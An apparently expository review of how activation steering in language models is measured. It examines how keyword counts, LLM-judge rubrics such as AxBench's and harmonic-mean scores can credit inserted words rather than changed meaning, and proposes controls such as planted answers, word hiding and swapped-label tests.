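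Turner and colleagues also tested steering on existing web text, classifying a document as wedding-related if it contained a listed word. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Steering multiplied perplexity by 0.875 on wedding-related sentences and by 0.994 on the others. The improvement on wedding-related sentences could come entirely from the listed words. A ratio of 0.875 means that the average log-probability per token rose by about 0.13. If one token in 20 is a wedding word, making that word 14 times as probable would account for the whole improvement.

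For comparison, they put the word *weddings* before each sentence without steering the model. Perplexity on the wedding-related sentences fell almost as much as with steering, to 0.890 of its original value, but rose to 1.132 on the others. They conclude that steering works at least partly by a different mechanism from adding a word to the prompt. This is reasonable, but it concerns words in the input. A vector can work differently from an extra input word and still act mainly by promoting words in the output.

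### Comparing the count with a judge's rating

An experimenter can check a keyword count against a judge's rating of the same answers at several steering strengths. If the extra concept words convey more of the concept, the rating should keep rising with the count. If the rating levels off while the count keeps rising, the count overstates how well strong steering works.

A rating that levels off does not rule out lexical injection. The judge's rating might depend only on the first few concept words, so that it levels off while the count keeps rising. To test this, the experimenter could run the word-only baseline at several word frequencies and see whether its ratings level off in the same way. A score that includes fluency can also level off because the text deteriorates as the concept becomes more prominent. Comparing the count with the concept rating alone would rule out this explanation.

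### Comparing target words with control words

A rising count for one list leaves open whether steering promoted the concept or everything of the same kind. A vector for Paris might make the model name cities in general. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, therefore compare two word sets. Their target set for Paris is *Paris, France, Eiffel* and *French*, and their control set belongs to a matched concept, Tokyo. The outcome is the change in

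log p(target words) − log p(control words)

which they measure on six neutral prompts, such as "My favourite … is". Suppose steering makes the Paris words 20 times as probable and the Tokyo words 15 times as probable. The target words alone show a gain of ln 20 ≈ 3.0, while the contrast shows only ln(20/15) ≈ 0.29. Most of the apparent effect was a general push toward cities.

A concept passes if its vector raises this contrast, the control concept's vector lowers it, and random vectors do not raise it. Wu and colleagues applied these tests to 24 concepts, scoring each one with a layer and strength chosen on other concepts. In five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, 71% to 100% of the concepts passed.

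Steering seemed to work better in larger models when Wu and colleagues scored only the probability of the target's first token, used a fixed layer and strength, and left the vectors unscaled. When they corrected any one of these choices, the trend was no longer significant.

The contrast can also reveal oversteering that would score highly on a keyword count. In Llama-3.1-8B, a moderate Paris vector produced a fluent story with a "charming Parisian street". A stronger one produced little except repetitions of *Parisian*, *Paris* and *France*. That output would get the highest possible word rate, but on the neutral prompts the difference between the two word sets rose with strength at first and then fell.

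A vector that only promotes words could still pass all the tests. Through the direct path to the output, a vector v changes the difference between one target word's logit and one control word's logit by

α(w_target − w_control) · v

If the Paris vector pointed only along the unembedding row for *Paris*, it would raise this difference. A Tokyo vector of the same kind would lower it, and random vectors would hardly change it. The controls therefore show that the effect is specific to one set of words, but not that the vector does more than make those words more likely.

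The extraction texts make this possibility harder to dismiss. Many of the sentences used to build the Paris vector name the city. Others only describe it, as in "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands", but *Eiffel* is also a target word. Wu and colleagues recommend building vectors from texts that leave out the name and evaluating them by something other than words. For example, one could ask the steered model which currency a visitor to its favourite city should bring. A model steered toward the concept of Paris should answer *euros*, which isn't on the target list.

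Abstract concepts had weaker effects than concrete ones. In Qwen3-8B, the average contrast was 20.4 for objects, 14.6 for cities and 7.5 for abstractions such as freedom and justice. Abstract concepts may be harder to steer, or a few target words may capture less of their meaning. A measure based on word probabilities cannot distinguish between these explanations. This matters because steering research is often about abstract concepts such as honesty.

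### Topic classifiers

A simple topic classifier can be misled by one repeated word, even though it uses far more words than a short keyword list. It treats each word as separate evidence and adds up the log-odds. Suppose a text about a bus strike has log-odds of −6 for the topic of weddings, a probability of about 0.25%. If *bride* is 20 times as common in wedding texts as in others, each appearance adds ln 20 ≈ 3. Three appearances raise the log-odds to +3 and the probability to 95%, although the rest of the text is about buses.

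Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested topic steering on summaries of news articles. The 50 topics came from latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. They used three scores, each of which relies on these topics' words:

- the weighted share of the topic's main words that appear in the summary, after reducing words to their dictionary forms
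- the share of the summary's tokens that match the topic's main words
- the topic's share of the summary according to the LDA model

For each topic, they built the vector by contrasting a description such as "This topic is about having kids, becoming a mother, giving birth" with the descriptions of the other 49 topics. The scoring list for that topic includes *kids*, *mother* and *birth*, which also appear in the description, so lexical injection alone could raise all three measures.

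This table shows the results for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The prompted condition uses an instruction to focus the summary on the topic, with no steering.

| Score | Neutral prompt | Topic prompt | Steering at strength 1 | Steering at strength 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main words present | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Matching tokens | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| LDA topic share | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.39 |

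At strength 1, steering did about as well as asking for the topic. Nearly four fifths of the rise in the LDA score came between strengths 1 and 2. Over that range, the share of matching tokens grew by 71%, but the score for the presence of main topic words grew by only 26%. One would expect this if the stronger vector partly made the model repeat the same topic words. The agreement between the scores is weak evidence that the meaning changed, since shuffling a summary's words would leave all three almost unchanged.

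Quality fell as the vectors became stronger. Braun and colleagues had a language model rate 250 summaries from 0 to 1. Average fluency was 0.98 without steering, 0.93 at strength 1 and 0.45 at strength 2. Faithfulness to the source was 0.93, 0.92 and 0.69 at the same strengths. These summaries seem to come from steering for readability, so the exact figures may not apply to topics. The comparison between automatic scores and the judge's ratings left out the topic scores, so it doesn't show that those scores match a reader's view of the topic. At strength 5, the text deteriorated so much that the topic scores fell as well.

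Braun and colleagues describe two stages of deterioration across the properties they steered. At first, the model invents facts that suit the target. One article described criticism of the airline Finnair over its flights in Ukrainian airspace. When steered toward positive sentiment, the model wrote in its summary that the airline "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". A sentiment classifier would give this sentence a high score because it is positive, although it reverses what happened. At higher steering strengths, the model repeats words strongly associated with the steering direction.

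The dataset's human-written summaries could help calibrate the topic scores. Each article has two, which focus on different topics. Scoring them would show how many topic words a good summary focused on one topic normally contains. If steered summaries score far above the human ones, the excess more likely reflects repetition than better focus.

### When counts miss the effect

Keyword counts can also underestimate steering, because a model can express a concept in words that aren't on the list. In *Identity as Attractor*, Vasilenko (2026) makes this argument about a vector extracted from a document that defines an AI agent's identity, including its priorities and memory. Vasilenko steered Llama 3.1 8B with this vector and gave each answer to five questions a score from 0 to 5 based on five criteria, such as continuity of memory and references to priorities.

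| Condition | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| No steering | 1.40 |
| Steering at strength 5 | 1.80 |
| Steering at strength 10 | 1.40 |
| Steering at strength 15 | 0.80 |
| Steering at strength 20 | 0.40 |
| Full identity document in the prompt | 2.00 |

Vasilenko calls keyword scoring "a lower bound on behavioral shifts", since the model may act like the agent but use other words. This is true only if the keywords produce no additional false positives, which the experiment does not establish. The average gain of 0.40 per answer is two points over five answers, and both come from the memory criterion, which rose from three answers to five. The source document describes the agent's memory, so steering may only have made the model talk about memory more. Vasilenko treats the result as exploratory because there were few questions and the scoring was primitive.

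Paraphrase can still hide a large steering effect from a keyword detector. Suppose steering raises the true share of cautious answers from 10% to 50%, but the model now expresses caution mostly by describing what could go wrong. If the detector's sensitivity falls from 80% to 20% and its false-positive rate stays at 2%, the detector flags 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 11% of answers, up from 9.8% before steering. The measured increase is 1.2 percentage points, when the true increase is 40.

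A neural classifier does not necessarily solve this, because the one Keeman used rarely recognised the intended emotion in stories without emotion words.

The difference between the measured and the true share shows which error dominates:

m − π = (1 − π)f − π(1 − s)

The first term is the share of answers the detector wrongly flags, and the second is the share it misses. In the original example without steering, they are 1.8% and 2%, so they nearly cancel and the detector looks accurate. They are 36% and 2% when steering only inserts words, and 1% and 40% when it changes behaviour through paraphrase.

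False positives are therefore likely to outnumber missed cases when the behaviour is rare, the answers are long, or the keyword list comes from the extraction texts. The reverse is likely when the behaviour is common and people can express it in many ways, or when it is an action that needs no particular words, as in the restaurant answer that recommended investing $2,000.

High steering strength can raise or lower a keyword count. The oversteered Paris model repeated the target words, which would raise its count, while the identity vector at strength 20 produced incoherent text with few of the expected features. A low count at high strength is therefore weak evidence that a vector fails to change behaviour, since the same vector might have changed it at a lower strength without making the text incoherent.

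## Scoring with a language-model judge

A language-model judge reads the whole answer. It can recognise caution expressed in words that no keyword list contains, and it can tell that "there is no need to be careful" is not cautious advice. Whether it uses these abilities depends on the question in its prompt. Several recent steering papers take their judge prompts from the benchmark AxBench, where the question is whether a concept is present in the text, so one inserted word can be enough for partial credit.

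### The three ratings in AxBench

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on lists of 500 concepts. For each concept, they took ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of requests to a chat assistant, and generated answers at several steering strengths. A judge then gave every answer three ratings, each 0, 1 or 2.

| Rating | What the judge reads | What it assesses | What it should disregard |
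| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept | Concept, answer | Whether the concept is clearly incorporated | Grammar, logical coherence |
| Instruction | Instruction, answer | Whether the answer is on topic | Grammar, coherence, informativeness |
| Fluency | Answer | Whether the writing is natural and correct | Completeness, relevance, informativeness, coherence with any broader context |

On the concept scale, 0 means the concept is absent, 1 means it is worked in only minimally or awkwardly, and 2 means it is worked in more fully and naturally. The judge writes a short explanation before each rating, which Wu and colleagues found works much better than asking for the number alone.

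They also tried a single prompt that covered everything, but the judge usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction. They added the fluency rating because a steered model can otherwise "cheat" by producing fragments that relate to the concept and the instruction but make no sense to a person. The rating helps guard against such incoherent text, but it does little against a grammatical sentence with an unnecessary *careful* in it.

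None of the three ratings measures whether the answer makes sense as a whole. In one example, the experimenters steered Gemma-2-9B toward "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" and asked it to explain natural selection. The model described natural selection as if it were a social event, calling it a resounding success and praising the attendees for engaging with the activities. The judge gave the answer a 1 for the concept, a 1 for relevance and a 2 for fluency, and each rating is defensible under its own prompt.

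The concept judge also isn't given the question. In the restaurant example, "Put in $2,000 and leave the rest in the bank" is cautious because the person asked about investing $20,000. A judge given only this sentence and the word *caution* lacks that context and might score it 0. The steered answer that repeats *careful* and *prudent* but still recommends investing the full sum would probably get at least a 1. The judge can therefore score an answer higher for using cautious words than for giving cautious advice.

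This is less of a problem for AxBench's own concepts, which come from labels for sparse autoencoder features, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment". If the goal is to make a model refer to rental equipment, an answer that does so is a success. The same judge prompt is riskier for honesty or caution, because an answer can mention them without being honest or cautious.

### What the harmonic mean rewards

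AxBench combines the concept rating c, the instruction rating i and the fluency rating f into an overall score, the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer can get only five different scores:

| The three ratings, in any order | Overall score |
| --- | --- |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 1.2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 |
| At least one 0 | 0 |

A fluent, relevant answer without the concept scores 0. If the model adds one forced mention and the judge gives it a 1, the score rises to 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. Expressing the concept fully adds only 0.5 more. Three quarters of the available points therefore depend on moving from no mention to a minimal one, which is the step lexical injection makes easiest.

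Answers can get the same score even when the concept affects them in different ways. In one AxBench example, a model instructed to work positive sentiments into its replies explained natural selection correctly, called the process fascinating and compared it to the work of a sculptor. The concept affected the tone of several sentences, and the answer scored 1.5, from ratings of 1, 2 and 2. Under the rubric, a dry explanation with one awkward reference to a pleasant experience could also score 1.5.

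Published averages are mostly lower than that, including the 1.18 to 1.27 reported by Scherbakov and colleagues. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that removes from a steering vector the directions that the target concept shares with other concepts. The method averaged 0.78 on AxBench concepts with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.84 with Gemma-2-9B. Prompting the same models to incorporate the concept throughout their responses averaged 0.97 and 1.03. A method that reliably added one forced mention to an otherwise normal answer would score higher than all of these averages if the judge gave each mention a concept score of 1.

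An average of 0.75 could come from full expression in three eighths of the answers and none in the rest, or from one mention each in half of them, so the average alone can't establish whether forced mentions produced the published scores. Researchers can distinguish these cases by publishing how many answers received each concept rating.

The harmonic mean can also influence the choice of steering strength. Suppose that at a low strength, nine answers in ten contain a forced mention of the concept but are otherwise fluent and relevant, so they score 1.5 each. The tenth lacks the concept and scores 0, which brings the average to 1.35. At a higher strength, every answer fully expresses the concept but reads a little awkwardly and drifts from the topic. Each is rated 2 for concept, 1 for fluency and 1 for relevance, which gives a harmonic mean of 1.2. An experimenter who maximises the average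 score would choose the lower strength, even though it only inserts mentions of the concept.

Wu and colleagues choose the steering strength using half of a concept's instructions and evaluate it on the other half. This reduces the chance that a lucky choice inflates the result. The split cannot correct a judge's bias toward responses that mention the concept, because the same bias affects both halves.

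### How other rubrics define presence

Papers that use other prompts, or adapt those from AxBench, still give some credit when the concept appears only weakly. Some of these prompts allow a bare mention more explicitly than others.

| Source and rater | What earns the lowest credit | What the rater should disregard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scherbakov and colleagues, judge | A minimal or awkward presence (1 out of 2) | Grammar, coherence |
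| Taimeskhanov and colleagues, judge | Any word linked to the concept (yes or no) | Whether the text makes sense |
| Xenos and colleagues, judge for emotions | A faint expression (25 out of 100) | Fluency, whether the answer follows the task |
| Xenos and colleagues, human raters | A passing mention or a single forced word (1 out of 2) | Writing quality, formatting, whether the concept belongs there |

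Scherbakov and colleagues improved on the AxBench prompt by giving the judge a description of the contrast as well as its name. For reward hacking, the description distinguishes an agent that solves the problem from one that only appears to. This gives the judge a reason to look beyond the words *reward* and *exploit*. But they still told the judge to score whether the concept is present and to disregard coherence, so it is unclear how the judge should score an answer that only mentions exploiting a reward.

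They also rated an unsteered answer to every prompt against the same target. Subtracting its score from the steered answer's removes credit the model would have received anyway, for instance because the prompt invites the concept. Any credit for words that steering added remains.

For emotions and personality traits, Xenos and colleagues had a judge rate the strength of expression from 0 to 100. They reported the highest rating a method reached while fluency and relevance both stayed above 85, instead of using the harmonic mean. This prevents strong expression from compensating for poor writing. It also gives more weight to strengthening an emotion or trait than to making it faintly appear, since moving from 25 to 75 counts for more than moving from 0 to 25. But the judge might still give a higher rating for anger to an answer in which the speaker declares fury in every sentence than to one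 in which the speaker quietly ends a friendship.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, kept the concept rating separate when they compared methods. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave 0 for no expression, 1 for partial expression and 2 for clear expression. They plotted this rating against side effects, including losses in fluency, mathematics and factual knowledge. In both models they tested, no activation steering method got a higher concept rating than their main prompting baseline without causing greater side effects overall.

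Rating these separately shows the trade-off, which a combined score would hide. The extra tests do not help detect lexical injection, though. A model that adds an unnecessary *careful* to its advice can still solve equations and answer history questions, so it would score higher on the concept with few side effects.

### Documented cases of false credit

Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil and used Gemma 3 12B to judge whether its answers were evil. As they steered more strongly, the share of answers labelled as evil rose, dipped and rose again. They found that the early rise came from sad texts, with words such as *cold* and *sad*, that the judge wrongly labelled as evil.

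The permissive prompt had allowed the judge to count related text as evil. A stricter prompt for the concept of evil required malicious harm or cruelty to be the dominant meaning and included examples of related texts that should not count, such as a string of words about sorrow, tears and winter. With this prompt, the early rise in scores was much smaller.

The revised prompt solved the original problem by narrowing the vocabulary that counts as evil, but it still allows credit for words alone. One of its positive examples is a list that includes *blood*, *cruel*, *punish* and *revenge*, and the prompt allows repetitive wording. The judge should therefore still accept a string of cruel words, even if the model neither describes nor recommends cruelty.

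Changing the judge model would probably not have revealed the problem. Taimeskhanov and colleagues compared four judges. An untuned model with 0.6 billion parameters was unreliable, while the instruction-tuned judges produced similar curves. Their agreement shows that they could apply the prompt consistently, but it is weak evidence that the prompt measured the right thing, because every judge was allowed to accept a single linked word.

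They also considered replacing the yes-or-no answer with a score between 0 and 1, but pointed out that this would probably not solve the problem by itself, because weakly related words might still receive some credit.

In a multilingual test by Scherbakov and colleagues, the false credit came from repetition. They steered Qwen3-8B toward 20 concepts and gave it three everyday prompts, such as a request to describe a favourite season, in seven languages. A judge rated from 0 to 2 whether each answer conveyed the concept. These are the averages:

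| Prompt language | α = 0.1 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English, German, Spanish | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mandarin | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Russian, Korean, Arabic | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

At the two higher strengths, the judge gave credit for only one of the 20 concepts, using the first person. The model's answers for that concept had degenerated into a repeated "I".

The averages also show that the judge rated the repeated "I" too highly. With a top rating of 2, one concept out of 20 can add at most 2/20 = 0.10 to the average. At α = 0.5, all three language groups averaged 0.10, so the judge must have given the repeated "I" the top rating nearly every time. The word is in the first person, but the model wasn't describing anything from its own point of view.

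In this test, Scherbakov and colleagues scaled the added vectors by a different average, which made them 10 to 16 times as strong as in the main experiment at the same α. The result therefore shows how the judge treats broken text, but it doesn't imply that the main scores came from repetition. In the main experiment, a fluency rating of 0 would also have reduced such an answer's overall score to 0. Researchers who report only the concept rating lose that protection, so they should also report the fluency rating for each concept and read examples wherever it is low.

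Even a published example can have ratings that don't fit the text. AxBench includes an answer about sunshine, laughter and a delightful picnic, again to the question about natural selection. The caption describes it as fluent but irrelevant, yet the printed ratings are 0 for the presence of positive sentiments, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, almost the opposite of what one would expect. They are identical to the ratings of the preceding example, so this may be a copying error in the paper rather than a mistake by the judge. An experimenter can find either kind of error by reading a few dozen rated answers.

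The judge's score can also level off while the model keeps adding words typical of the concept. For 20 concepts in Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues found that raising α from 0.25 to 0.5 increased the share of these words from 2.83% to 3.99%, while the average overall score rose only from 1.33 to 1.35. The judge was therefore not simply counting words, but a score that levels off doesn't rule out lexical injection, for the reasons given earlier.

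### What agreement with human raters establishes

Researchers often validate a judge by asking people to rate the same answers. Xenos and colleagues did this with 296 answers from four steering methods and an unsteered model. Twenty-three people rated the answers without knowing which method produced each one. They rated fluency from the answer alone, then saw the instruction and finally the concept, so that later information could not influence earlier ratings.

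The people and the judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, ranked all five conditions in the same order. The new method received an average overall score of 1.01 from both. Agreement on individual answers was more modest:

| Rating | Identical ratings from two people | Gwet's AC2 | Rank correlation between people and judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept | 54.8% | 0.508 | 0.548 |
| Instruction | 67.4% | 0.796 | 0.548 |
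| Fluency | 71.1% | 0.780 | 0.194 |

Gwet's AC2 measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement. Only 94 of the 296 answers had more than one human rater, so the figures for agreement between people are based on those 94.

Human raters agreed least when rating the concept, which matters most for a claim about steering. Their ratings correlated moderately with the judge's, but part of this correlation may come from easy cases. The pool included both unsteered answers, most of which presumably lacked the concept, and answers from the strongest method. A judge can distinguish those two groups even if it can't tell a forced mention from a meaningful change. Calculating the correlation within each steering method would be a harder test.

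For fluency, the difference was mostly that the judge was stricter than people. People gave 77% of the answers the top rating, while the judge gave 175 of the 296 a 1. On average, the human ratings were 0.33 points higher. The overall scores matched at 1.01, possibly because differences between the separate ratings happened to cancel.

The instructions for the human raters matter more than any of these correlations. Xenos and colleagues kept the AxBench definitions of 0, 1 and 2 and added clarifications. They told raters scoring the concept to give a 1 for a passing mention or "a single forced word", and to ignore whether the concept belonged in the answer. They explain that without the second instruction, raters systematically marked down out-of-place insertions.

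People had therefore noticed the feature that distinguishes lexical injection from a more natural change. Asking them to disregard it made their task match the judge's, which is reasonable for checking whether the judge applies its rubric correctly. But their agreement with the judge then cannot show whether the rubric distinguishes text that only mentions a concept from text whose meaning reflects it.

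Suppose that 100 steered answers include 20 that advise caution, 60 that only contain an inserted caution word, and 20 that do neither. A judge that credits any mention of caution accepts 80. A person following the same instructions accepts the same 80, so the two agree on every answer. If the person is instead asked whether each answer advises caution, they accept only 20, and agreement with the judge falls to 40%. Adding raters would make either agreement figure more precise, but the judge's mistake of crediting inserted words shows up only when raters are asked whether the answer advises caution.

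The choice of concepts limits the study in a similar way. Eight of the ten concept descriptions refer to words, phrases, terms or references, such as "words related to fishing activities and experiences". A response can fairly satisfy that description by mentioning a fishing rod. The study therefore supports using the judge for this kind of concept, but gives much less support for using it to decide whether a model has become more cautious or honest.

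Before the main task, each person also rated two answers with known ratings. One repeated the same sentence three times and had to get a 0 for fluency. The other was an unsteered answer to an unrelated request and had to get a 0 for the concept. Neither tested how people would rate an answer that used a concept's words without conveying the concept.

### Asking the judge about meaning

The simplest repair is to change the rubric so that a mention earns nothing by itself. For caution, an experimenter could write:

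- 0: The answer gives no reason for caution. Words such as *careful* and *prudent* do not count as reasons.
- 1: The answer gives a reason for caution but treats it as minor.
- 2: The answer gives a reason for caution and treats it as important.

This rubric measures expression. The expressive restaurant answer, which warns that the person could be left without rent money, would get a 1 or a 2 even though it recommends the full investment. The answer that repeats *careful* should get a 0. The judge should report what the answer recommends in a separate question, because scoring reasons and recommendations on one scale would again combine two different outcomes.

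The judge's prompt also needs to include the user's question. Without it, the judge may be unable to tell whether a sum is large or a warning is relevant. But including the question can lead the judge to give higher scores to helpful answers, as in the combined prompt that Wu and colleagues abandoned. Scoring helpfulness in a separate call reduces this risk.

A rubric should also allow credit when the concept's name never appears. Scherbakov and colleagues told the judge that checked their vectors' detections in real conversations to score what the wording "expresses or enacts", even if the conversation doesn't name the concept. This instruction would help a judge recognise the $2,000 recommendation as cautious. The judge could still credit the word *careful* as well, so the prompt also has to exclude bare mentions.

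Examples in the prompt can clarify the distinction. The revised prompt for evil improved when it included related texts that should receive no credit. For caution, the most useful negative example would contain several caution words but recommend the risky option without giving any reason against it. The positive example should express caution without using any of those words. If every positive example contains *careful* and no negative example does, the prompt will again lead the judge to mistake the word for caution.

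A judge may fail to follow even a good rubric, and the judge's written explanations can help to locate the problem. If most explanations for a rating of 1 or 2 quote only a listed word, the judge is probably still giving credit for mere mentions. Explanations that describe reasons or consequences are encouraging, but they don't necessarily reveal what determined the rating.

### Hiding the concept words

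The experimenter can also remove the words from the answer before the judge reads it. Unlike blocking the words during generation, this doesn't affect how the steered model writes the answer.

The numbers below are invented and continue the earlier caution example. The judge rates each answer twice, first as written and then with the listed caution words replaced by neutral fillers.

| Condition | Rating of the full text | Rating with words hidden |
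| --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Word-only baseline | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Steering | 1.3 | 0.4 |

Steering raises the rating by 0.9 when the judge sees the full text but by only 0.1 when the listed words are hidden, so most of the gain depended on those words. If the steered answers had kept a rating of 1.1 with the words hidden, the judge would have found other evidence of caution in them.

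When hiding a word lowers the judge's rating, a large fall is harder to interpret than a small one. Hiding *risky* in "this investment is risky because most of your savings would be in one business" leaves a clear reason for caution, but hiding it in the short answer "this is too risky" removes the whole point. The experimenter should therefore read the answers whose ratings fall most.

The edits can also give the concept away. A judge can infer both missing words in "a [blank] investor is [blank] about risk." Steered answers would contain more blanks than unsteered ones, and this difference could itself affect the rating. Using neutral fillers instead of blanks makes the concept harder to infer, though it can make the text strange. Replacing the same number of words in the unsteered answers controls for the amount of damage to the text.

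The experimenter can also have a second language model summarise each answer without using the listed words, then have the judge rate the summary. For the mention-only restaurant answer, a good summary would be "The answer recommends investing the full $20,000." This avoids blanks and keeps the recommendation, but the summarising model might report that an answer urges restraint just because it contains the word *careful*. The experimenter therefore has to check some summaries against the originals, especially those that change the rating.

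### Comparing steered answers with the word-only baseline

A judge can also compare two answers to the same question. The experimenter generates one with the steering vector and one with the word-only baseline, matched for word frequency. The judge receives both answers unlabeled and picks the one that gives stronger reasons for caution. Showing each pair in both orders guards against bias toward the first or second answer.

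If the judge picks the steered answer in about half of the pairs, the test gives no evidence that steering made the answers more cautious than inserting words did. If it picks the steered answer clearly more often, that is evidence that something besides the inserted words affects its choice, though this may only be unlisted synonyms or better word placement. The experimenter should therefore ask the judge to explain its choice and should inspect the pairs.

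Small samples can miss a useful difference. If steering wins 58 of 100 independent pairs, the 95% interval for its true win rate is roughly 48% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from a tie. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 58%, a test needs about 300 pairs. Answers to the same question are not fully independent, so 300 different questions would be better than ten questions with 30 answers each.

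The judge should also be allowed to declare a tie. Forcing it to choose between two equally cautious answers adds noise and makes it more likely to choose based on irrelevant differences, such as length. The experimenter should decide before the test whether to count a tie as half a win or report it separately.

The people who validate the judge can compare the same pairs of answers, but they shouldn't know which answers came from steering. Their instructions should ask which answer gives better reasons for caution. Asking which answer contains more of the concept would again let inserted words count as successful steering.

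### Planting answers with known errors

An experimenter can measure false credit most directly by inserting *careful* or *prudent* into ordinary unsteered answers, without changing the reasons or the recommendation, and having the judge score them. A second set of answers should convey caution without using those words. Mixing both sets with real answers keeps the judge from treating them as a separate task.

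Suppose an experimenter prepares 50 answers of each type and gets these invented results from an AxBench-style judge:

| Planted answer | Rated 0 | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Average overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither caution words nor caution | 47 | 3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Caution words only | 5 | 35 | 10 | 1.45 |
| Caution without the words | 30 | 15 | 5 | 0.65 |
| Both | 2 | 18 | 30 | 1.74 |

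The last column assumes that every answer is fluent and on topic. For answers that contain caution words but don't convey caution, the average is (35 × 1.5 + 10 × 2) / 50 = 1.45. Their false-credit rate is 45/50 = 90%, compared with 6% for answers with neither the words nor the meaning. The judge also misses 30 of the 50 answers that convey caution without using those words.

This judge would rank a vector that only inserts words far above one that changes the meaning without using those words. A steering score of 1.3 would also be below the 1.45 that empty mentions can get, so it could come from a vector that only inserts words.

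AxBench already includes a prompt that could help create some of these tests. Wu and colleagues wrote it to produce training and test data by inserting words related to a concept into the middle of an existing text, even if this makes the text less coherent. It could also produce answers that only mention a concept, but someone would need to check that the insertion hasn't changed the meaning.

AxBench also includes hard negatives, which are texts that use a related word in a different sense. For a concept about rivers, a hard negative might use *bank* to mean a place that keeps money. AxBench uses these texts to test whether a vector can detect a concept, but not to test the judge that scores steering. Giving them to the judge would show whether it responds to a word even when the context rules out the intended meaning.

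Answers that convey a concept without using its words take more work to produce. For emotions, people can start with Keeman's stories, which contain no emotion words. For caution or honesty, they may have to write the answers themselves. A second person should confirm that the answers convey the concept, because otherwise the judge might miss it only because the writer didn't get it across.

The planted answers should resemble the steered answers that the judge will score. If steered answers usually contain six caution words, planting only one in each test answer may underestimate the false-credit rate. The experimenter can plant the same number of caution words and place them where the steered model tends to use them. The planted answers should also match the steered ones in length and fluency.

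The rubric's writer should also set aside some planted answers for testing the finished prompt. After seeing a judge credit *cold* as evil, the writer can add *cold* to the negative examples, but the test answers should show whether the new prompt also rejects irrelevant words the writer did not have in mind. If the judge gives no false credit to 50 new answers, its true rate of false credit could still be as high as about 6%.

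People who validate the judge should rate the planted answers under the same instructions as the real ones. If they also credit most of the empty mentions, their agreement with the judge is not evidence against lexical injection.

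## Testing steering where word and meaning call for different answers

A transfer test is most informative when the same fixed vector would lead to different answers depending on whether it promotes a word or a concept. For the restaurant question, the prompt could end with an instruction to reply *prudent* to invest $2,000 or *daring* to invest the full $20,000. Half of the prompts would swap the two words. With the original wording, a caution vector should favour *prudent* whether it works through the word or the meaning. After the swap, a vector that promotes the word should still favour *prudent*, which now means investing $20,000, while one that promotes caution should favour *daring*, which now means investing $2,000.

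Suppose steering shifts the log-odds of *prudent* against *daring* by w because of the word and by m because of the meaning. If these effects are additive, the total shift is w + m with the usual key and w − m with the exchanged one. If the measured shifts are 3.0 and 1.8, then w = (3.0 + 1.8)/2 = 2.4 and m = (3.0 − 1.8)/2 = 0.6, so four fifths of the shift with the usual key came from the word. The experimenter also has to check that the unsteered model can use the exchanged key.

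### Steering a model to notice contradictions

In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos applied this principle to logic. They had models compare two statements and answer "entailment" if the second follows from the first, or "contradiction" if it conflicts with it. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" almost every time, so it got 99.7% of the 11,427 entailment items right and none of the 4,957 contradictions.

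To correct this, they subtracted the model's average state on failures from its average state on successes. According to the paper's appendix, both sets consisted of 100 contradiction items, so every success ended in the word "contradiction" and every failure in "entailment". This makes p = 1 for the label in the earlier contamination formula. The vector may contain something about noticing contradictions, but it also contains the full difference between the two labels.

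The paper's main text describes the sets differently from the appendix, with mostly entailment items as successes and mostly contradictions as failures. If the main text is right, the model answered "entailment" in both sets, and the label was not confounded with success in this way. The explanation depends on the appendix being right.

The experimenters added the vector at layer 13 of 16, at first only on the rules that the model had failed. Accuracy on those rules rose to 100%, as it did in three other models, and accuracy on the remaining rules did not fall. Neither result is informative. The correct answer under the failed rules is always "contradiction", so a program that always printed that word would also score 100%. Accuracy on the other rules could not have fallen, because the experimenters did not steer on them.

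They then added the same vector on 500 items from two rules that Llama already handled well:

| | "Entailment" (correct) | "Contradiction" (wrong) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 498 | 2 |
| Steering | 202 | 298 |

Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. A model that had become better at detecting contradictions should not report them where there are none, but pushing it toward the word "contradiction" would produce these errors. A vector extracted by principal component analysis instead of averaging lowered accuracy to 44.2%. On more natural sentences from the inference dataset MNLI, a vector built from failures on that dataset lowered accuracy to 35.4%.

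Accuracy can also hide such a reversal. On 100 questions about family relations, where the correct answer was "entailment" for half and "contradiction" for the other half, Llama scored 50% both with and without steering. Without steering, it answered "entailment" to every question. With steering, it answered "contradiction" to every question, which corrected 50 answers and made the other 50 wrong.

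### How much the controls add

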